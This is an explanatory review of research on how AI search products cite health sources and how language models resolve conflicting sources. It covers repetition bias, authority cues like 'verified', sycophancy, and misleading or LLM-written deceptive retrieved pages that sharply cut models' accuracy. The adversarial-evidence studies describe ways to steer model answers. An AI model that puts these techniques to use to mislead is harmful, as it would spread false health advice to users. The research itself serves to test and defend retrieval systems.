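In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy (*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, 2025). They took most of the questions from a public record of real searches and wrote the rest as variants, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions. Health and wellness sites were the largest category among the sources they cited, with a significantly bigger share than in the ordinary results. Wikipedia made up about 1%.

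Only 11% of the Overviews included advice or a suggestion to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this concerning, but they acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice. The overall percentage doesn't distinguish between questions that may not need it, such as how long baby acne lasts, and those that probably do, such as a pregnant woman's question about a medicine.

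Their comparison with featured snippets shows why the choice of page matters. A featured snippet is an older Google feature that quotes a passage, usually from a single web page, above the results. Google showed a snippet and an AI Overview together in 322 cases, and about a third of these pairs were inconsistent. Most of the mismatches involved numbers, such as different ages or waiting times. A few pairs directly contradicted each other, including one about whether feta cheese, which can carry bacteria that cause miscarriage, is safe in pregnancy.

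Google also appears to withhold some Overviews after generating them. Hu and colleagues found 157 Overviews that were in the code of results pages but not shown to users. These answered the question less well than the visible ones and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Researchers who record only what appears on screen miss this filtering, so they can't tell whether good results come from choosing good sources or from removing bad answers later.

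### Better or worse than ordinary results?

Xu and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Agnoli and colleagues. Xu's team used trending queries from March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews on all kinds of topics. They scored the sources on an existing scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, where Reuters gets 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the other links on the first page of results. In the health category the averages were 0.74 and 0.65, though these come from only 74 Overviews.

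The comparison depends heavily on how many links count as the first page. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per page, rather than the traditional ten, and half of them led to social media, video sites and forums. Few people would read that far down the page. When the team counted only the links near the top, the advantage of AI Overviews disappeared.

| Ordinary links counted | Average for AI Overview sources | Average for ordinary links |
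|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The figures for AI Overviews vary a little because each row includes only the searches in which both sides had a site with a score.)

Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the first five search results and found that the Overviews cited slightly worse sources. Xu and colleagues used the same cut-off and found the same. Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with about ten links per page and found that the Overviews cited better sources, which also fits the table. Among the sites that appeared most often in their data, social media and online shops made up 17% of the AI Overview citations and 35% of the ordinary links.

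The three audits suggest that AI Overviews use slightly worse sources than Google's top few results, but clearly better ones than the results page as a whole. Reading the Overview's sources is therefore slightly worse than opening the first two links, but probably better than scrolling down to a Facebook post.

Claims about user-generated content also conflict partly because studies differ in what they count. In Xu and colleagues' health category, user-generated content made up 10.7% of AI Overview citations and 26.7% of first-page links. But Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2026 conference presentation by Nick Hagar and Nicholas Diakopoulos, which found that, outside health, AI Overviews rely on user-generated content more than ordinary results do. SE Ranking also found YouTube more prominent in AI Overviews, where it ranked first, than in ordinary results, where it ranked eleventh. However,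 SE Ranking left out the separate video boxes that Google often adds to a results page. Including them would make the ordinary page look much more dependent on YouTube, and AI Overviews less dependent by comparison.

### Why the share of reliable sources varies so much

SE Ranking's 34% is about half the share of institutional sources in the English-language audits, but the firm measured something different. Its "more reliable" group excludes general news media such as NDR and includes health insurers, private practices, pharmacy chains and online pharmacies, which other researchers would treat as commercial. SE Ranking also counts the MSD Manuals as a trusted medical source, while Jacques and colleagues classify them as a commercial site.

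SE Ranking's claim that German government health institutions receive just 0.39% of citations also depends on how the firm categorized sites. Deda describes gesundheitsinformation.de as the government's official health portal and lists it among the ten most cited sites. Her figures imply that the portal alone received about 1.25% of all citations, about three times the total for government institutions. SE Ranking must have put it in another category, perhaps trusted information providers, which includes sites connected with government.

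But relabelling wouldn't close the whole gap between the German study, where academic sources received 0.48% of the citations, and Nguyen and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, where they received 18.0%. The type of question probably contributes, because some of the mental health questions were about how well a treatment works, and those drew 56.9% of their citations from academic sources across the three products. Language probably contributes too, because medical journals publish mostly in English, so a German query has fewer of them to match.

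Nguyen and colleagues translated three of their questions into six other languages. When annotators asked in Japanese, 77% of the citations went to Japanese sites. When they asked in Spanish, only 11% went to sites from Spanish-speaking countries, and many of the others were Spanish-language pages on US government sites. The annotators were all in the United States, which may have affected these results. The team suggests that the assistants use whatever authoritative material exists in a language, wherever it comes from. ChatGPT cited no sources in a third of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and AI Overviews cited none in 30% of its answers in Hindi.

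Jacques and colleagues asked for sources with every question, which might also have distorted their audit. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of such a request by comparing answers with and without "List your Sources." In the consumer products, no type of source gained or lost more than 2.1 percentage points. Jacques and colleagues' request therefore probably had little effect on the mix of sources, though their wording and version of ChatGPT differed from those in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

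The request has a much larger effect when researchers query a model through its developer interface instead of the consumer product. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their audit that way with GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. It searched the web for 19% of the English questions without the request and 99% of those with it. It cited only 21 sites in English, none of them commercial, while ChatGPT cited 641. An audit of the model alone would therefore give a very inaccurate picture of what ChatGPT's users see.

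Some audits score whole sites, while others score individual pages. Xu and colleagues' scale gives nearly every page on a site the same score, so a hospital's lecture on YouTube is rated the same as a video selling detox tea. The scale was also designed for news and covers only 60% of the links in AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues' method can distinguish two pages on the same site, but only by visible markers such as dates and disclosure statements.

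### Why commercial pages and videos do well

The simplest explanation for the commercial pages is that AI Overviews need more sources than the top few results provide. This explanation fits Agnoli and colleagues' counts well, since the hospitals largely kept their places and commercial sites filled many of the extra ones. But it doesn't explain why commercial sites in particular got those places.

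AI search tools may cite commercial publishers partly because these publishers so often have a page built around the user's exact question. This would fit the results of Nguyen and colleagues' audit, in which medication questions led to drug-information companies and questions about help in a crisis led to charities. Some mistakes also show that similar wording alone can bring up a page. One question about anxiety medication brought up Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise among a dozen links to Mayo Clinic. Another, about diagnosing depression, led to a data-storage system called DSM, which is also the abbreviation for psychiatry's main diagnostic manual. But nobody has measured how much similar wording helps commercial publishers.

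The evidence that length and markup affect citations is weaker. Jacques and colleagues found that 68.4% of the commercial pages ChatGPT cited had more than 1,500 words, compared with about a third of hospital and government pages. Commercial pages were also more likely than government pages (86.8% against 61.3%) to have schema markup, which is code that tells software what each part of a page contains. But hospitals, whose pages were much shorter, received more than twice as many citations as commercial publishers, so length can't be essential. None of these teams tested whether adding markup to pages increases their citations.

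Marketers sell services, under names such as "answer engine optimisation", that promise to get a company's pages into AI answers. Jacques and colleagues collected their data partly to have a record from before these methods became widespread. Their audit can't show whether the methods work, but repeating it in a year or two could show whether AI tools cite commercial sites more often.

The companies' free products cited commercial sites more often than their models did in the developer-interface tests. Commercial sites made up 25.7% of citations in Google's AI Overviews, but 12.5% when Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash with its search tool. The share fell from 22.7% to zero for OpenAI, but only from 18.0% to 16.3% for Perplexity. This suggests that something Google and OpenAI add to the model in their products brings in commercial pages. But the companies don't disclose which models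 run their free products, so the difference could also come from the models.

YouTube supplied 7.7% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews, while all social media and video sites together supplied 1.5% in ChatGPT and 1.0% in Perplexity. If health videos were the best match for people's questions, the other two products would probably cite them more. Google owns YouTube, so it may have better access to transcripts, cover videos more fully in its search index, or choose to promote its own site. The audits don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

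Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies could also affect which sources get cited, but none of the audits recorded which publishers had one. Some good sources may also be missing because they refuse access, though the evidence for this is limited and indirect. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' data-gathering programs more often than misinformation sites do. If medical publishers do the same, AI tools may cite some commercial pages because better sources blocked access.

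## How does a language model choose between sources that disagree?

When retrieved pages disagree, most language models prefer institutional sources, but repetition of a claim, a close match to the question, or a technical tone can easily outweigh that preference. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with invented material. With real pages, it is hard to tell whether a model relied on a hospital's name or on information from its training.

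### An experiment with invented facts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided that problem by making up both the facts and the sources. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset, each with a table of attributes. They then made variants of each table by changing one attribute to an equally plausible value, producing 7,440 conflicting pairs.

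One pair of tables describes a small business owner called Sarah Kim. The tables agree on her height, education and hair colour, but one gives her date of birth as 14 August 1987 and the other as 15 October 1986. She is fictional, so a model can't determine which date is right.

The team then attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. These sources were fictional too, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the user @GrantedMortal7505. The team gave the model both tables and a multiple-choice question about the date of birth, with the two dates as options A and B. They presented every pair twice, once in each order, because many models favour an option just for its position.

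The team tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Instead of only noting which option a model picked, they recorded the probability it gave to each one and scaled the two to add up to 1. They could then measure how far naming the sources shifted the answer:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

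Suppose A is the registry's date, and a model gives it a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source, perhaps because that table comes first. With the sources named, the probability rises to 0.72, so the preference for the registry over the social media user is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. With the tables swapped, the registry's date might go from 0.44 to 0.52, a preference of 8 points. The average is 10 points. (These probabilities are invented.)

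In this example, naming the sources changes the answer only when the registry's table comes second, because the probability crosses 0.5 only in that order. A preference of 10 points therefore doesn't mean that the model changes its answer 10% of the time. The measure also can't show whether a preference makes answers more accurate, since neither date is true.

### Which sources the models followed

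All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the combined ranking across models was government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

The preference for one source over another can be small. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4. Its choice depended far more on whether a claim had a source than on which source it was.

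Every model also tended to side with the newspaper that had the larger circulation or the user who had more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just favoring larger numbers. Titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." had only a weak effect, though academic expertise has little bearing on facts such as Sarah Kim's date of birth. These results suggest that a model answering a health question could give some extra weight to a wellness influencer with a million followers if the follower count appears in the retrieved text.

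Asking a model which source it finds more credible does not reliably reveal these preferences. Schuster and colleagues asked the models about 15 contrasts between sources, giving 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139, the stated preference went the same way as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it went the opposite way. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mismatches with real news outlets, journals and shops. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant favours guidelines therefore has to test it on conflicting pages.

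The models could also answer "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice given two equally plausible dates, but most rarely did.

### Why repetition matters

Schuster and colleagues then tried three ways of strengthening the weaker side, social media users, against a single government table. They measured how much the preference changed from the one-against-one comparison.

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference |
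|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Every model favoured social media over government when the social media claim appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. Adding a second user without a second copy changed little, and the models still favoured government. The shift came mostly from the repeated text, not from the number of people who agreed. People have a similar weakness. They tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

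A guideline may state its advice once, while many commercial pages and posts copy a competing claim from each other. For example, five wellness pages on pancreatic cancer might take "avoid fatty food" from the same article, and the model would read that sentence five times. Query fan-out could add more repetition if several searches return the same page and the software doesn't remove duplicates.

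Repetition can also help the better advice, because hospitals, charities and health services often restate what guidelines recommend and supply many of the pages that assistants cite. The danger is greatest on questions that those institutions don't cover, or where a recent guideline has changed the advice and most pages still give the old advice.

The effect may be smaller in real searches because the experiment used identical copies, while websites usually reword what they borrow. Results may also vary between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effects of repetition in simulated social media depended on the model.

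### Training a model to ignore copies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that repetition shouldn't influence its choice. Schuster and colleagues found that this helped, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, worked better. The researchers used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a "teacher" that stayed fixed and a "student" that they trained. The teacher saw each pair of tables without repetition, while the student saw it both with and without a repeated table. Training penalised the student whenever its probabilities differed from the teacher's, so it learned to answer as if the table weren't repeated. The repeated version carried 80% of the weight in this penalty and the plain version 20%.

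Together with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility, this training cut repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The largest cut came when information from a government source competed with information that had no source. There, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, while the ordinary preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the method also worked on types of source that the student hadn't seen.

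However, the team tested the method on only one small model, and again used exact copies. The method also preserves a model's original preferences, so if a model barely distinguishes a health agency from a forum user, training it to ignore repetition won't fix that.

Removing duplicates before the model reads them would take fewer resources. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this would work in their experiment but argue that it is harder in real systems, where copies aren't identical and it matters who is repeating the claim. Their results suggest a compromise of showing a shared claim once and listing everyone who makes it. In their experiment, naming two users above one table influenced the model little more than naming one.

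### A close match to the question

Schuster and colleagues put every claim in the same kind of table so that writing style couldn't affect the result. In an older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein did nearly the reverse. They collected real web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, removed the addresses and dates, and showed models one passage for "yes" and one for "no". A passage's win rate was how often the model's answer agreed with it across many such pairings.

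Relevance to the question raised a passage's win rate the most. Just adding an opening line that said the text was about the question gave a passage a substantial advantage. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect on the win rate or even lowered it.

This could help commercial health publishers, whose pages are built around the reader's question. The models in the study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, and the researchers told them to use only the text provided. The result is a reason to test current assistants for the same weakness, but it doesn't prove they have it.

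### The word "verified"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. Tentative wording misled the five open-weight models least, and the word "verified" misled them most.

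Developers already train models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, but that training may not protect them against false claims from sources that seem credible. Most of the models deferred to the verified source more often than to a user who claimed to be an expert. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise reports that a false claim sways models far more often when it comes from an apparently credible outside source than when the user believes it.

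Kumar and Chopra also examined the internal activity of some of the open-weight models and found a pattern linked to endorsements by sources. Removing that pattern lowered agreement with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points in three models. Removing the pattern linked to users had a much smaller effect on that agreement. Deference to sources and deference to users are therefore at least partly separate, and correcting one may not correct the other.

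Anyone can call their own page verified. Among the pages ChatGPT cited in Jacques and colleagues' audit, commercial pages carried statements of medical review far more often than journal articles did. If such statements affect models the way Kumar and Chopra's notes did, they would give commercial pages an advantage over journals. These studies did not test that, and a bare note beside a trivia question differs greatly from a footer on a health page.

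Deference to experts can also be useful, as an experiment with medical exam questions shows. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to each question saying that someone, ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician, favored a particular answer. One small DeepSeek model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 35.6 points when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, compared with 1.9 points when the student did. It also became more confident in its mistakes. But when the physician endorsed the right answer, its accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

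On those figures, following the physician would improve the model's accuracy as long as the physician was right more than about 48% of the time. For a stronger model that already gets 95% of questions right, good endorsements could raise accuracy by at most five points, while bad ones could lower it by far more.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that adding citations to claims lowered models' factual accuracy, even on claims they would otherwise have judged correctly.

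### Technical and clinical style

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as how common a disease was. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported statistics that its study couldn't have produced. In one business example, the source reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, where about 2 points would be normal.

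The models usually gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. A source with valid statistics was more influential than one that only described its method, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at around 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's precision looked suspicious, but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%.

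The models could often spot the problem when they were given the claim alone. In the public health scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible statistic 96% of the time when asked to review it, but questioned it in only 1.7% of its reasoning when four sources were competing. GPT-5.4 identified the statistic only 20% of the time when asked to review it. Jargon about methods that didn't suit the subject added almost nothing to a source's influence.

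Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting the models to check the statistics only made them more sceptical of all statistics, including valid ones. However, their figures suggest that some models partly distinguished between impossible and valid statistics. When Opus was prompted to check whether the numbers were consistent, the weight it gave to the dissenting source fell by 0.24 when that source's statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate completely.

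These results don't necessarily contradict Wan and colleagues, who found that scientific references hardly helped. Describing how a study worked is different from adding references to a web page, and the models tested here are about two years newer.

Clinical language may have a similar effect. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which researchers led by Mahmud Omar inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. In one note, the false advice was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The team also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors. According to ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, models accepted the false claims in 46.1% of tests with hospital notes, compared with 8.9% of those with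 social media posts.

The two sets differed in content as well as style, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that models are more likely to accept claims written in a clinical style. Reddit myths are often well known and widely debunked, so a model's training data may have included corrections of them. A false line about milk in one patient's notes is new, and everything around it is true. A fairer test would put the same claim in both styles.

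*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* compared different framings of individual claims and found that appeals to authority made models more likely overall to accept a claim, while most other kinds of faulty argument made them less likely to. ConsultantLive gives an acceptance rate of 11.9% for claims that appealed to popularity. Telling a model that everyone believes something may therefore make it more cautious, even though showing it the same text twice makes it less cautious.

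Language models don't always favor a source with a scientific title. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how credible people and models found the same vague New Age statements when they came from a scientist and from a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist higher, but the models favored the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, the models favored the scientist. If models favor speakers who suit the wording, they could favor an "energy healer" as a source on energy healing.

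### Tests with newer models and real publishers

Khan and colleagues attached the names of real sources to content with the same meaning. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. This is the most encouraging result for health searches, since it suggests that models' preference for a source depends on its expertise in the topic. But the models were fairly small, and the study compared the journal with other academic venues, not with WebMD or a forum.

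How much a model favours a source also depends on whether it recognises the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. A model might similarly give less weight to a hospital's videos if it is given only a channel name.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. They swapped the source labels on pairs of results that met the same requirements. In academic searches, a preferred label raised a result's chance of being chosen by 14.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 13.5 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Across the models and types of search, a result that met one requirement fewer than its rival was typically chosen 68% of the time if it came from a preferred site and its rival from a disfavoured one,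 but 2% of the time if the sites were reversed.

The same team showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products and put an invented shop's name on the better one in 80% of the examples. Afterwards, the models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. Models also relied more on the shop's name when a detail such as the price was missing. Snippets from health pages often leave out the evidence, so they might also lead models to rely more on the source's name.

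| Study | Some of the newest models | Material | Health content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 | Invented records and sources | None |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Mini | Real publisher names, matched content | Medical papers and journals |
| Kumar and Chopra | GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Trivia with a short note | None |
| Pradhan and Goley | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 | Invented workplace chats | One public health scenario |
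| Song and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash | Live web search | None |

None of these studies gave a recent model a real guideline and a real commercial health page that disagreed, then swapped their names. That experiment would show directly how much a guideline's name affects the model's choice.

### Whether the answer mentions the disagreement

Instead of choosing between sources that disagree, an assistant can tell the reader about the disagreement, but models often fail to do so. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 of Wan and colleagues' contested questions with conflicting pages. They split each answer into claims and checked every claim against every page. For about 51% of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims, at least one page supported the claim and another contradicted it. Asking for a more balanced answer lowered that only to about 50%. The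 results for GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B were similar.

A claim that acknowledged both sides generally didn't count as contested, so the score mostly reflects statements that were firmer than the pages justified. But the score treats all pages alike, so an assistant that plainly states that vaccines don't cause autism would score worse if one of its pages came from an anti-vaccine group, even though hedging would make the answer less accurate. For health questions, it is useful to distinguish real disagreement among experts, such as over the age to start mammograms, from a bad page that happened to turn up in the search.

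## What happens to the answer when a misleading page is retrieved?

If a search returns one misleading page and nothing else, a model that usually answers health questions correctly will often repeat the page's mistake. It does so less often when the search also returns a correct page, and rarely when most of the pages are correct. Much of the evidence comes from test collections that researchers originally built for search engines.

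### Health questions with known answers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search software on shared material. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker describe 50 questions they wrote about whether a treatment works, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" They looked up each answer in a credible source, then labelled the treatment helpful for half the questions and unhelpful for the rest, including ice on a burn. The teams' software searched a 2019 snapshot of the web containing over a billion pages in English.

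For 35 of the questions, NIST's assessors read pages that search software had found. They judged whether a searcher would find each page useful, whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and how credible it was. The organisers later determined whether each page was correct by comparing its position with the known answer, so a page recommending ice for a burn counts as incorrect.

TREC (2021) told assessors to call a page useful even if they thought it was wrong, because misinformation causes trouble when people find it useful. Assessors were to give low credibility to advertising, personal blogs, forum posts and claims that contradict well-known medical consensus. The organisers combined the judgments into a score from 12, for a very useful, correct and highly credible page, down to −3, for an incorrect page with excellent credibility. An incorrect page with low credibility scored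 −1, since fewer people are likely to believe it.

The 2020 collection, described in *Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, 2020), is narrower. Its questions are about COVID-19, such as whether gargling salt water prevents it, and its documents are news articles from the first four months of 2020.

### One page at a time

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave language models pages from both collections. They kept only questions with at least one helpful page, which agrees with the medical consensus, and one harmful page, which contradicts it. That left 27 questions from 2021 and 22 from 2020, with up to ten pages of each kind per question. The harmful pages from 2021 all had good or excellent credibility ratings, so a careful reader might well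 have trusted them.

Each of six models answered every question without a page and then with one page at a time. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether each answer agreed with the consensus. These are the results for neutrally worded questions from 2021:

| Model | No page | One helpful page | One harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
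| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% |

The retrieved page affected accuracy far more than the choice of model did. The weakest model with a helpful page did better than the strongest model without one, and every model was wrong more often than right when given a harmful page.

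Whether searching improves answers therefore depends on how often the search finds a correct page. If a share h of the pages is helpful and the rest are harmful, GPT-4.1's expected score is:

98.2h + 37.7(1 − h)

This is higher than 88.9, GPT-4.1's score without a page, only if h is above about 0.85. The threshold is about 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.56 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered fewer questions correctly without a page and so had fewer correct answers that a misleading page could change. The calculation ignores neutral pages and assumes that the assistant reads only one page. The thresholds are rough because the scores without a page come from just 27 answers per model, and GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-5 amounts to two questions.

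An early version of ChatGPT already had this weakness. Zuccon and Koopman (2023), in *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, found that it answered 80% of 100 TREC questions correctly on its own. When they added a page arguing for or against the treatment, it answered 63% correctly, even though they had told it to use its own knowledge as well. The second figure covers only 35 of the questions, so the two aren't directly comparable.

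Models resisted harmful pages much better on the COVID questions. After reading one, GPT-4.1 still agreed with the consensus 70.3% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 80.2% of the time. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers put extra effort into training models against COVID misinformation. The difference may also come from the pages themselves, since the COVID collection contains early pandemic news and the other contains general web pages. If training does explain the gap, people asking about less publicised conditions have less protection.

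### Good and bad pages together

An assistant usually answers from several pages, so tests that mix pages are more realistic. Amirshahi and colleagues ran these tests only on GPT-4.1. They also added deceptive pages, which a language model had written or altered to mislead. When they gave GPT-4.1 one such page with a neutral 2021 question, its answers agreed with the consensus between 4.4% and 62.9% of the time, depending on the kind of page.

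The next table shows what happened with the most misleading kind, on 2021 questions worded to lean towards the right answer.

| What GPT-4.1 read | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|
| One deceptive page | 1.7% |
| A helpful page, then a deceptive one | 39.1% |
| A deceptive page, then a helpful one | 45.0% |
| Eight deceptive passages, then two helpful ones | 4.35% |
| Eight helpful passages, then two deceptive ones | 100% |

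One helpful page made a big difference, but GPT-4.1 still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Two helpful passages among ten had almost no effect. Good sources can help a model answer correctly, but against pages this deceptive they need to be more than a small minority of the text the model is given.

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that the order of the two pages hardly matters, because the margins of error overlap. But in all three comparisons they describe in detail, GPT-4.1 did about six to eight points better when the helpful page came second. The second page may therefore have a small advantage.

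The eight-to-two results are less precise than they look, because the 2021 percentages move in steps of about 4.3 points. That implies around 23 questions, so 4.35% is probably a single right answer. The larger group of passages also always came first. Its eight passages give the same advice, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can sway a model even when it adds no evidence. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more good evidence from the effect of repetition.

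In a further test, a reranker chose the ten passages by relevance. More than 90% of them were deceptive, and GPT-4.1's agreement on neutral 2021 questions fell to 13.0%. However, deceptive pages made up about 77% of the documents available for those questions, because the researchers had added six for every helpful one. The result shows that ranking by relevance won't remove deceptive pages, but it is little evidence of how often they would appear in an ordinary search.

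### When the question assumes the wrong answer

People often ask health questions with an answer already in mind. To imitate this, Amirshahi and colleagues rewrote each question to suggest either the right answer or the wrong one. For a question about ice on burns, the user could say that their doctor recommends ice, then ask, "Can you give me more information on how it works?" In the opposite version, the user would say they had heard that ice helps but didn't believe it, and ask the model to agree.

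| Model and page, 2021 questions | Leaning right | Neutral | Leaning wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no page | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1, helpful page | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1, harmful page | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5, no page | 85.2% | 81.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5, helpful page | 96.9% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5, harmful page | 47.4% | 43.4% | 36.5% |

Without a page, GPT-4.1 answered about six fewer of the 27 questions correctly when the user had a false assumption. A helpful page removed most of that drop for GPT-4.1 and all of it for GPT-5, which is a good reason to search when a user seems to have the wrong idea. Both models scored worst when a false assumption was combined with a harmful page.

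GPT-4.1 was an exception to this pattern on the COVID questions without a page, where it did equally well whichever way the question leaned. The misleading questions also differ in more than what they assume. When a treatment doesn't work, the misleading version cites a doctor and asks how the treatment works rather than whether it does. A model that answers that question will sound as if it agrees that the treatment works. Some of the effect may come from the doctor's authority, and some from the request for an explanation.

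Hu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Google's AI Overviews. For 118 of their questions, the neutral, "safe" and "unsafe" versions all produced an Overview. The researchers coded each Overview as mainly positive, mainly negative or neutral about the topic, and found no statistically significant link with the wording (p = 0.08). If wording had no effect, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

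The two studies don't really conflict. Asking whether a food is unsafe hints at an answer, while saying that a doctor recommended it takes the answer for granted. Hu's team also measured the tone of the Overviews, not their accuracy. And Google searched the web for each question, so many Overviews probably drew on helpful pages. Such pages also largely cancelled the effect of wording in Amirshahi's experiment.

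### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the TREC experiment on 2026 models, but several teams have run similar tests. The largest, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), added false statements to 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Adding one false statement that supported a wrong option lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its originally correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 65.0%, even though Gemini had scored slightly higher on the unaltered questions.

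The same team also added a true statement for the right option and a false one for every wrong option. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added statements. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers, while one of the other models lost 52.0%. This supports the idea that one good source can keep an answer correct even when false claims outnumber it. But each false statement backed a different option, so the false statements competed. Eight wellness pages that all recommend the same useless supplement would be more likely to mislead a model.

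Unlike web pages, these are single sentences attached to exam questions, and some may have been unfair. Clinicians and other reviewers who checked a sample thought the official answer was still correct in 84.3% of cases.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of the same questions to compare two kinds of false statement. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time after an invented clinical claim, but 49% of the time after a bare assertion that the option was correct. If web pages work the same way, a page that simply states the wrong answer could mislead the model more often than one that argues for it. Such assertions raised GPT-5.4's choice of the false option by only 4 points when they came from the patient, compared with 71 when they came from an authority. So newer models may handle a user's own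 mistaken belief fairly well, but handle a false claim less well when the user attributes it to a doctor.

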